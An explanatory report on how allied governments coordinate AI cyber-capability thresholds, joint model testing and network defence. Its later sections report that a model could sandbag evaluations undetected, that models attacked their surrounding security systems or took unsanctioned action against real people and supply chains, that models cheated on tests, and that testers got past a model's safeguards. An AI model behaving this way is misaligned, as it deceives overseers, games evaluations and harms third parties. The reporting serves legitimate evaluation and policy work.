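# Allied coordination on AI security thresholds and joint cyber defence

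## What allied governments are trying to coordinate, and through which groups

Allied coordination on AI security is the effort by friendly governments to agree on when an AI model is dangerous enough to need special handling, who may use such a model, and how to defend their networks against what it can do. Here, "allied" governments are those that share a defence treaty, an intelligence-sharing arrangement, or membership of the G7 or the European Union. Some of the groups in which they meet have a much wider membership.

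Officials had discussed AI risk for years, but cyber risk became pressing on 7 April 2026, when the US company Anthropic announced a general-purpose language model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in every major operating system and web browser without human guidance. It could also chain several flaws into one attack. Anthropic decided against a commercial release. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* quotes the company's reason, which was that frontier models could "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has something to gain if its model is seen as dangerous, though BISI also mentions external evaluations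 and CSIS points to similar announcements by other leading companies.

Attackers and defenders find software flaws in the same way, but defenders have more to do afterwards. They must write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else, distribute it, and rely on thousands of organisations to install it, while an attacker needs only one machine without the fix. If both get the same AI model on the same day, the attacker can therefore benefit from it sooner. To give defenders a head start, Anthropic first gave the model to Project Glasswing, a consortium whose members maintain critical software and include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, according to a Carnegie Endowment paper by Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026). In June it added 150 organisations in fifteen countries. The paper also says that in 2025 China-linked groups used Anthropic's Claude against foreign governments and critical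 infrastructure, in the first publicly reported large-scale operation of this kind.

This affects other countries as well as the United States because they use much of the same software. A flaw in a widely used browser exposes ministries and hospitals on every continent. Fixing its own machines also does little to protect a country if a supplier abroad remains insecure. In June 2017, attackers slipped the NotPetya malware into an update of a Ukrainian accounting program, and it crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and the US drug maker Merck.

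The models come from very few countries, mostly from US companies, followed by Chinese ones. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem for nearly every other country and recommends "sovereign AI" strategies, meaning AI that a government can rely on without another country's permission. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) addresses the same middle powers' anxiety about cyber security and concludes from past crises that they are stronger working together. The two recommendations are compatible, but they compete for the same money and officials.

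### The terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models that qualify change from month to month, so a rule that names particular models soon becomes outdated.

Rule-makers have two main ways of identifying the models they worry about. A *capability threshold* is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government must take a set action. For example, a rule might bar a developer from publicly releasing a model that can break into a well-defended company network unaided. Applying such a rule requires testing the model. A *compute threshold* is a legal line set at an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. A regulator can apply a compute threshold from the developer's records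 without testing the model, even before training ends. But computation is only a stand-in for ability, and engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

People often confuse a model's capability with a government's *risk limit*, the amount of expected harm the government will accept before it restricts a model. Suppose two governments agree that misuse of a model could cause an attack costing €2 billion, and that the chance of this in a given year is 5%. The expected harm is then €100 million a year. A government with a limit of €50 million would restrict the model and one with a limit of €200 million would not, even though they accept each other's test results. Suppose the developer then adds *safeguards*, measures to prevent misuse of the model's dangerous abilities or theft of the model itself. If these reduce the chance to 1%, the expected harm falls to €20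 million and both governments allow the model, although it is as capable as before. Governments rarely write down such numbers, and the probability would be a guess if they did. But the example shows why even perfect joint testing may not lead to a joint decision.

A *national AI institute* is a government body that tests advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An *export control* is a rule that requires a government licence before goods, software or technical knowledge pass to foreigners. Under US law, that can include foreigners who are already in the United States, which matters for a product that people use through a web browser.

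### Knowledge, limits and access

Coordination can mean at least three things. Governments can share knowledge about how to test a model, what the tests found, and which flaws attackers are currently using. They can also agree on when a model must be restricted, or on who may use a restricted model. A government may want one of these and refuse the others.

Knowledge is the easiest thing to share, because a government that passes on a warning gives up little freedom to act. Governments can even share it with countries that are not allies. VOA (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected to use the Asia-Pacific summit of November 2026 to work out with China how the two countries could warn each other of AI safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. Bessent discussed an emergency notification mechanism with his Chinese counterpart in September, but it was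 not yet operating. The US is willing to discuss such exchanges even though it would be very unlikely to license its best cyber model to China. Some knowledge is more sensitive, because a detailed test report on how a model broke into a system also serves as instructions for doing so.

Limits are a bigger commitment, because a government that accepts them has to restrain its own companies, perhaps when it would rather not. They also work only as long as the makers of comparable models take part. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries no longer believe anyone can confine strong offensive AI skills to well-meaning users. No company or government can later withdraw an "open-weight" model, because anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Uren infers the agencies' view from a joint warning they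 issued in June 2026. In that warning, published in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the agencies urge faster patching and tighter control of networks but do not discuss restricting models. The inference is still reasonable, and if it is right, a limit gives defenders only some extra months, which could be worth having if they use them.

Access becomes an issue only once a company or government limits it, but it can then become the most bitterly disputed of the three. A company set the limit in the case of Project Glasswing. The US government set one with its export-control directive of 12 June 2026, which required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, according to ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). An ally without access still runs software in which the model can find flaws, but cannot use the model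 to find them first. That ally may have no wish to set limits of its own, may be content with the warnings it receives, and may want only access.

### The groups

No single body handles all of this. Six groups do most of the work, with overlapping members and very unequal powers.

The Five Eyes is an intelligence-sharing partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States that grew out of the Second World War. Its members' cyber agencies exchange secret threat information and publish joint advice. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the June warning was signed by the US National Security Agency, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one agency from each of the other four countries. Each agency has powers under its own country's law, but the group has no joint power to order a company to do anything.

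The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. It has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. Its leaders can agree on a common position, and in 2023 they endorsed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

The EU, with 27 member states, is the only one of the six groups that makes binding law. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from the developers of the largest general-purpose models, including US developers that sell in Europe, and can fine them. The EU therefore has more power over AI models than the other groups, but it has much less power over intelligence agencies and armed forces because national security remains the responsibility of each member state.

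NATO is a defence alliance of 32 countries in Europe and North America. Its members promise to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, and since 2014 they have agreed that a cyber attack could be serious enough to trigger that promise. NATO protects its own networks and helps members protect theirs, but it does not regulate AI developers.

The body closest to the technical work is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the International Network). AISI (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The International Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name at a meeting in San Diego. The United Kingdom became its coordinator at the same meeting, according to the UK government's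 *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Dropping the word "safety" fits what the International Network produces. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, NIST, the US standards agency, announces a list of key practices and open questions for automated tests of AI capabilities. The list helps institutes measure a model in the same way, but the International Network has no authority to decide for its members how much capability is too much.

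Pax Silica is the newest of the six. The United States launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts seven founding signatories and 25 by August 2026, along with 35 countries that had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. The European Commission signed for the EU in June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* explains that Pax Silica is not a treaty and does not appear to bind anyone as a treaty would. Its founders did not intend it to restrict models. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, saying that "governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction".

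On 15 November 2026, ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The signatories call the protection of "sensitive technologies" a shared endeavour. They define these technologies by the harm their loss would cause, and include goods, software and knowledge whose theft would give a hostile actor a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. The definition is broad enough to cover the files of a frontier model, but the signatories do not name any models, set a threshold or specify who may use what. They plan to form working groups, and one of the five proposed so far would deal with "SI security and resilience". SI stands for "super intelligence", the term the White House now requires US officials to use for AI, as The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) explains.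 A footnote allows other signatories to interpret the term as artificial intelligence.

The ten are the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Only Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom have mutual defence treaties with the United States, though the other five partners cooperate closely with it and some host its forces. The wider membership includes Kazakhstan, which has a defence treaty with Russia. Canada belongs to the Five Eyes, the G7, NATO and the International Network but is only an observer in Pax Silica. A government willing to discuss port security with all of these partners might hesitate to share its test results for a model that can break into networks.

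The EU and national governments hold the power to restrict a model. The US government matters most because most of the AI companies involved are under its jurisdiction. The work of the International Network and the Five Eyes consists almost entirely of sharing knowledge. No group exists specifically to coordinate access to models.

### What would count as better defence

Joint defence has improved if attackers succeed less often, if their successes do less damage, or if the *exposure window*, the time between when attackers can exploit a flaw and when the fix is installed, gets shorter. Officials also tend to report meetings and signatures as progress, but these are only easy to count and don't keep attackers out of a hospital's computers.

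The window of exposure runs from the day attackers have a working attack to the day an organisation installs the fix, so it can grow even when patching gets faster. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, attackers used to need ten days after a flaw was announced to build a working attack, and a typical organisation installed the fix on day 30, so it was exposed for 20 days. Now AI lets attackers finish on day 1, and an allied campaign gets the fix installed by day 25. The campaign can accurately report that patching is five days faster, but the organisation is exposed for 24 days. A measure of exposure therefore has to start from the day attackers have a working attack, which is harder to determine than the day the fix is installed.

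Counts of intrusions can mislead. The law firm Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) reports the 2026 results of the best-known yearly count, by the US telecoms company Verizon. In more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, exploited flaws had overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way in, at 31% against 13%. This is a useful baseline for a policy built around finding and fixing flaws. But the share for flaws would fall if more breaches came through stolen passwords, even if attackers exploited just as many flaws. The total number of breaches can also rise simply because better detection and stricter reporting rules uncover more of them. Damage is perhaps the fairest of the three measures for the public, who care more about whether a hospital cancelled operations than whether someone broke into its systems, but victims are least willing to disclose it.

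Even a real fall in all three would not show that a joint arrangement caused it, because software makers, insurers and the organisations themselves are working on the same problem, many of them with their own AI tools. To show that the arrangement helped, evaluators would want to compare organisations that received an early warning, or early use of a restricted model, with similar ones that did not, and check whether the first group closed its flaws sooner and suffered fewer break-ins.

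## How a capability threshold is set and tested, alone and jointly

Setting a capability threshold is one of several linked decisions. Someone imagines how a model could cause great harm and describes the ability this would take. Testers choose a test to stand in for that ability and score the model on it. Someone then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and, if it has, the corresponding safeguards apply. Governments can disagree at any of these steps, and a joint test covers only the choice of test and the scoring.

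The process of setting and testing a threshold is easiest to follow at a company. OpenAI, the US maker of ChatGPT, publishes the wording of its thresholds, and in September 2026 it placed a model at its highest level of cyber risk for the first time.

### From a threat scenario to safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The economic threshold is well above the damage from NotPetya, one of the costliest cyber attacks so far, which is usually estimated at about $10 billion. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the company can measure it and describe a plausible way for it to lead to such harm. The harm must also be immediate or beyond repair, and it must not have been possible, at least at that scale or cost, with the tools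 of 2021.

The company has two scenarios for cyber risk. In the milder one, attackers carry out the same kinds of attack as they do now, but far more of them. Skilled labour limits how many organisations a criminal group can attack in a week, and a model that does the work removes that limit. In the more serious scenario, one person or group acting alone uses a model to find and exploit flaws in almost any software, including that of military and industrial systems.

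Each scenario has its own definition of the dangerous ability. A model is at the "High" level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A model is at the "Critical" level if, with tools but no human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them. It is also Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

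Neither statement contains a number, so testers have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened" one is, and then find something they can score.

A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a player breaks into a small practice target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. Each exercise tests one skill on a target built to be solvable, so such a score does not show that a model can attack a reasonably hardened company. Still, the rapid rise was a good reason for caution. OpenAI began to plan as though every new model could reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

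OpenAI took the same approach to GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. The burden of proof can matter as much as the wording of the threshold. A developer that acts when it cannot rule out an ability will restrict a model earlier than one that waits for proof, even if both use the same definition and tests.

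By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the definition. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes evidence from benchmarks and from experts. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Because Astra might have seen answers to public problems during training, OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened a prepared file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

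This is strong evidence, but for a somewhat narrower claim than the definition makes. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, even if many others run on them. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the outside evaluator Irregular, is also more reserved. It reports that Astra consistently found and exploited high-impact flaws across a range of targets, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings may be right, since "hardened" has no agreed meaning. A government with only Irregular's assessment could reasonably have placed Astra at High.

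The level determines the safeguards. At High, OpenAI requires safeguards against theft of the model and, before outsiders can use it, against misuse. Large-scale use inside the company also requires safeguards against harmful actions that the model takes unprompted. At Critical, the 2025 text calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI delayed parts of the work, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing that it was Critical. OpenAI judged that its new safeguards had reduced the risk sufficiently, and it initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's own test, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

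OpenAI writes the scenario, sets the threshold, interprets the scores and makes the decision about a model it wants to sell. Nobody outside the company had to agree. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. This arrangement does not always produce lenient verdicts, since OpenAI was stricter with Astra than Irregular's findings alone would have required. Still, an ally that has to protect its hospitals will want a test that is independent of the seller.

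### The UK's simulated corporate network

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has built a test that is closer to a real attack than a capture-the-flag exercise. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network where a model must carry out a 32-step attack, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. The model starts with access to the network. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the network has about 20 machines in four separate sections, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. Each run ends when the model has used 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

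Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. A few weeks later, UK AISI tested a newer version. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also became the first model to complete a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. In July, UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 succeeded in 1 of 10 runs, compared with 6 and 7 of 10 for the most capable models in earlier tests.

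| Model | Reported in 2026 | Complete takeovers | Average steps out of 32 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 16 | UK AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | 22 | UK AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | not stated | UK AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | not stated | UK AISI |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 17 | CAISI |
| Most capable US models | July | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 | CAISI |

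The simulated network is easier to attack than most real ones. It has no active defenders or security software, models aren't penalised for setting off alarms, and the builders made sure that the attack can be completed. UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. A perfect score would therefore not settle whether a model meets OpenAI's definition of High, which refers to "reasonably hardened" targets, let alone Critical.

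Tests of this kind also become outdated quickly. If allied governments had agreed in April 2026 to restrict any model that completes the attack, their rule would have applied to one model. By August it would also have applied to four publicly released closed models and Kimi K3, whose developer had announced that anyone would be able to download it. Success rates on UK AISI's shorter tasks are now so high that the institute has to limit models to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare them. Even with that limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. The institute is now building networks with active defences. Allies that want a lasting agreement would do better to agree on how they will choose and replace tests than to write a score on one test into the agreement.

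### When two institutes disagree by chance

A language model's output is partly random, so the same model can succeed in one run and fail in the next. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of its true success rate.

Suppose two governments agree to restrict any model that completes the simulated attack in at least half of its runs, and a new model's true rate is 60%, so it should be restricted. An institute that runs it ten times has a 17% chance of seeing four or fewer successes and clearing it by mistake. If two institutes test the model separately, the chance that exactly one clears it, leaving the governments with opposite verdicts, is 2 × 0.83 × 0.17, or about 28%, even if both institutes do their work properly. With 100 runs each, the chance of a mistaken clearance falls to just under 2% and the chance of opposite verdicts to about 3%.

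How much the extra runs help depends on how far the model is from the line:

| True success rate | Opposite verdicts, 10 runs each | Opposite verdicts, 100 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 50% |
| 60% | 28% | 3% |
| 70% | 9% | below 0.1% |
| 80% | 1% | practically never |

The institutes will disagree about half the time on a model that sits exactly on the threshold, however many runs they do. For most other models, more runs solve the problem, and they are not expensive. UK AISI put the price of a full run at roughly $85 for two of Anthropic's models, so 100 runs would cost about $8,500. Even if a newer model costs several times as much, a government can afford this for a decision that affects a whole industry. The institutes could also pool their runs and issue a single verdict, provided that they test in the same way. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a free tool that could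 limit the extra runs to tests whose results are still uncertain.

In the published results, the two versions of Mythos Preview scored 3 and 6 out of 10, but this gap is weak evidence that the newer version is stronger. If both had a true success rate of 45%, their scores would still differ by three or more in about one comparison in four. The newer version also completed the second network, which is better evidence that it is stronger.

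An attacker may not need a model that succeeds half the time. A model that succeeds in one run out of ten, as Kimi K3 did, has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. A failed attempt on a real network might alert the defenders, but many small organisations have nobody monitoring theirs. Setting the threshold at a 50% success rate is therefore a decision about how much risk to accept.

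### Errors that more runs do not cure

More runs bring an institute's estimate closer to the true success rate for its own test method. If a second institute uses a different method, its estimate will approach a different rate, and more runs will make each institute more confident in its own result without closing the gap between them.

The token limit in a test can affect how capable a model appears. When members of the International Network tested two open models in 2025, they doubled the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens and got almost no additional successes. When UK AISI tested Mythos Preview in 2026, the model was still improving at 100 million tokens. A limit that barely affected the weaker models would have hidden much of the stronger one's ability. The tools and instructions that testers give a model can also change its score, so an institute that is better at getting the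 most out of models will report higher scores. A model's name is not enough to identify what an institute tested, since UK AISI got its results of 3 and 6 out of 10 from two versions both called Mythos Preview.

Institutes also have to choose whether to test with safeguards on or off. In the comparison with Kimi K3, CAISI and UK AISI switched off the outer safeguards of the US models, which is the right choice for measuring what a model can do. It also approximates what a thief could do with a stolen copy. An ordinary customer gets a version that refuses many of the same requests, so an institute that tested the public version could accurately report far fewer successes. A determined customer can do more than an ordinary one but less than a thief. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, UK AISI needed six hours to develop a method that got past GPT-5.5's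 safeguards for every malicious cyber request it tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. Kimi K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting attacks in the tests.

The hardest problem is that a model may recognise a test and hold back, which would make it look less capable than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that Astra could underperform in evaluations without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI had instructed it to evade them, so the result shows that the model can hide its ability, not that it does so unasked. Errors that overstate a model's ability are already common. In July 2026, UK AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. A model that finds the hidden text by a shortcut scores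 a success without having the skill the test is supposed to measure.

Tests of how a model behaves, rather than what it can do, are even more sensitive to their design. OpenAI gave its models very hard tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra never did. Later in September, UK AISI announced that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they trust, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be true because the models faced different situations. But two governments that each saw only one of the results would disagree about whether Astra was safer than earlier models.

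### The International Network's joint tests

Most of the International Network's joint work has focused on these differences in method. Members concluded from its first two exercises, in November 2024 and February 2025, that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". The February exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it.

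The third exercise, published in July 2025, was the largest and the first to focus on agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the part on cyber attacks.

For fraud and leaks, the members tested two models, one closed and one open, on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including English, Mandarin Chinese, Telugu and Kiswahili. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), explains that the members took most of the tasks from public collections and adapted them, for example by turning a request for advice on how to do something harmful into an instruction to do it. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport.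 In others, an innocent request led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to someone else. A third group contained an ordinary trap, such as a password in one of the posts the agent was asked to publish. An agent failed if it carried out a harmful task or refused an innocent one.

The models did badly, with best pass rates in any language of about 57% for the closed model and 35% for the open one. Models in an earlier exercise, which tested only conversation, had reached about 99%. Overall, pass rates were slightly higher in English than in the other languages, at around 40%, but not in every kind of task. The tasks and models had changed between the exercises and the numbers were small, so the comparison is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

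A finding about scoring matters more for allied thresholds. In Seah and colleagues' exercise, two further models marked the agents' work, and human annotators then checked it. The models disagreed with the humans on whether the agent had passed in 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient in most languages. The humans could see the automatic marks, which if anything would have made the two agree more often than if they had marked independently. Institutes that rely on automatic marking to save money could therefore reach different verdicts from the same record of what an agent did.

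In the cyber part, the UK, Australian and EU institutes ran two open models on two public sets of hacking exercises. They all started with the same settings and ten attempts per task, then each changed something to see how it affected the scores. One model got worse as the testers raised its "temperature", which controls how random its output is, while the other hardly changed. Small changes to the tools or instructions didn't make much difference. Faults in the test machines may have mattered more. The models ran into such faults on between 13% and 40% of the tasks they failed. Each of these tasks could still be solved another way, but some of the failures probably had more to do with the machines than the models. The institutes could only find this out by reading the records of individual runs.

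These lessons were useful, but they came from models weaker than those that worry governments now, and the members said they were studying methods more than models. The United States, which has most of the relevant companies, does not appear among the participants of the second or third exercise.

A government can also take part in a joint test without being able to repeat it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each member's role in the three published exercises and found that the institutes that led them also ran the models. Kenya moved from annotating results in the earlier work to designing tasks on fraud and impersonation in the third exercise, but there is no record of its institute running a model. Adan and colleagues note that this does not show the institute would have been unable to run one. The difference matters when a government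 is deciding whether to restrict a model, because a government that cannot run the test has to rely on an ally's result.

Running such tests has also become more dangerous. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that during one of its routine cyber tests, AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute has since changed the security of its testing systems. If a well-funded institute can lose control of a test, smaller ones may reasonably prefer not to run the most capable models, which would leave even fewer governments able to check a result.

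In 2026 the Network's members turned to smaller tests and written guidance. Singapore and South Korea followed up the finding on leaks with a joint test. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) covers 12 routine office tasks, such as preparing for a new employee, and five ways an agent might expose data without an attacker. In July the Network met in Seoul and completed its first guide to good practice, which addresses the areas where the earlier exercises had gone wrong. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers the settings under which a model produces its answers, the criteria for scoring them, and ways to draw out a model's full ability.

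The guide leaves a tension between openness and security. Canada's institute argued in an accompanying essay that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but should withhold sensitive cyber datasets and ways around safeguards. This is sensible, because publishing that material would help attackers and let developers train models on the answers. But another institute cannot repeat a test it has never seen, so allies need a private channel for sharing what they leave out of their public reports.

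### Tests and partnerships between pairs of countries

Two governments with close security ties can arrange such channels more easily. The United Kingdom and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. By the end of that year, their institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

The Kimi K3 test of 2026 was different because the model came from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company over which neither government has authority. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. The two institutes published their results on 23 July. The way the company hosted the model limited them to a small selection of tests, but defenders had the results before the model became available to download and therefore impossible to withdraw. On ExploitBench, it never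 reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the most capable models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. This is probably the best example so far of what a joint test can do for cyber defence.

In May 2026 the United Kingdom agreed with Australia to share research and good practice in testing, and in June it issued a joint statement with Germany. On 13 October it renewed a partnership with Canada that dates from 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes regular exchanges on the abilities of frontier models and the use of Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports. Those channels could carry the details that a public report has to omit. The two countries also plan to develop compatible security standards, but on joint tests they promise only to explore "coordinated evaluation activities".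 The agreement sets no threshold and does not oblige either government to act on the other's findings.

A larger group of nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, went a little further on publication. According to the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they agreed on 9 November to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make it much easier to see whether two institutes had measured the same thing. The governments include the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Japan, but not the United States. The declaration does not contain a common threshold either.

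### What a shared result leaves open

A well-run joint test can settle whether a particular version of a model, with a stated set of tools and a stated budget, can carry out a particular attack. It can also expose a fault in one institute's method before it causes a diplomatic dispute. Governments would need at least this much agreement on method for one to accept another's results as its own.

The decision to restrict a model also requires other information, some of which differs between countries for good reasons. The simulated network resembles that of a small company with weak defences. A country whose town councils and clinics mostly have similar networks faces more harm from the same model than a country that has spent ten years improving its networks. Governments also have different estimates of how many attackers would use the model, and only some have intelligence about the groups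 involved. They could narrow these differences by sharing more facts.

Their risk limits could still differ, and the Kimi K3 results show how little a score helps in setting one. CAISI's report says the model performs "significantly below" the best US models, and also that it can attack small, weakly defended networks without human guidance. Both statements are true, so an official who wants to avoid restrictions can quote the first, while one responsible for a network of rural hospitals can quote the second.

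## Where allied governments draw the line, and why they differ

Allied governments' laws differ widely on when a model needs special rules. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP of training computation, while South Korea, California and New York set theirs ten times as high, at 10^26. The US federal government measures cyber ability instead and keeps its threshold secret. The United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Australia have no such threshold in law.

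| Government | What it measures | Level | Who decides | What follows | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Training computation, or comparable capability or impact | Above 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security; the Commission can restrict the model | Yes, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
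| US (federal) | Cyber ability | Secret | Director of the NSA | The government gets access up to 30 days before other trusted partners | No |
| California | Training computation and the developer's revenue | Above 10^26 FLOP; full duties above $500 million a year | The law applies automatically; the state attorney general enforces it | Published safety plan, report on each new model, incident reports | Yes, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
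| New York | Training computation and the developer's revenue | As in California | The law applies automatically; the state attorney general enforces it | Similar to California, with faster incident reports | Yes, from 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| South Korea | Training computation and further criteria | At least 10^26 FLOP | Ministry of Science and ICT | Risk management and a report to the ministry | Yes, with fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |
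| UK | Abilities that UK AISI chooses to test | None | No one has a specific power to restrict a model | UK AISI shares its findings with the developer and the government | No |
| Japan | No fixed measure | None | National government | Investigation, guidance and advice | A duty to cooperate, without fines |
| Canada | No fixed measure | None | No one has a specific power to restrict a model | Voluntary code and research by its institute | No |
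| Australia | No fixed measure | None | Existing regulators | Existing laws and tests by its institute | Only through general laws |

### Binding duties in the EU

Under the consolidated text of the AI Act in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore to pose a "systemic risk". The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its abilities or impact are comparable, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

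A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold. It must test the model, including by trying to misuse it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers who let anyone download their models have the same duties. The EU has binding rules that apply before release but no licensing system, so no official has to approve a model before it goes on sale.

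Most large developers plan to meet these duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drew up in 2025. Signatories must always assess four kinds of risk, including help with cyber attacks. EU law decides which companies need a limit on acceptable risk, but each signatory proposes its own limit and promises not to release a model that exceeds it.

The code also covers who inside a company is responsible for the decision. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the system works. The people doing these jobs must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. These requirements could matter a good deal in a company where the leaders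 who want to sell a model also judge whether it is safe enough.

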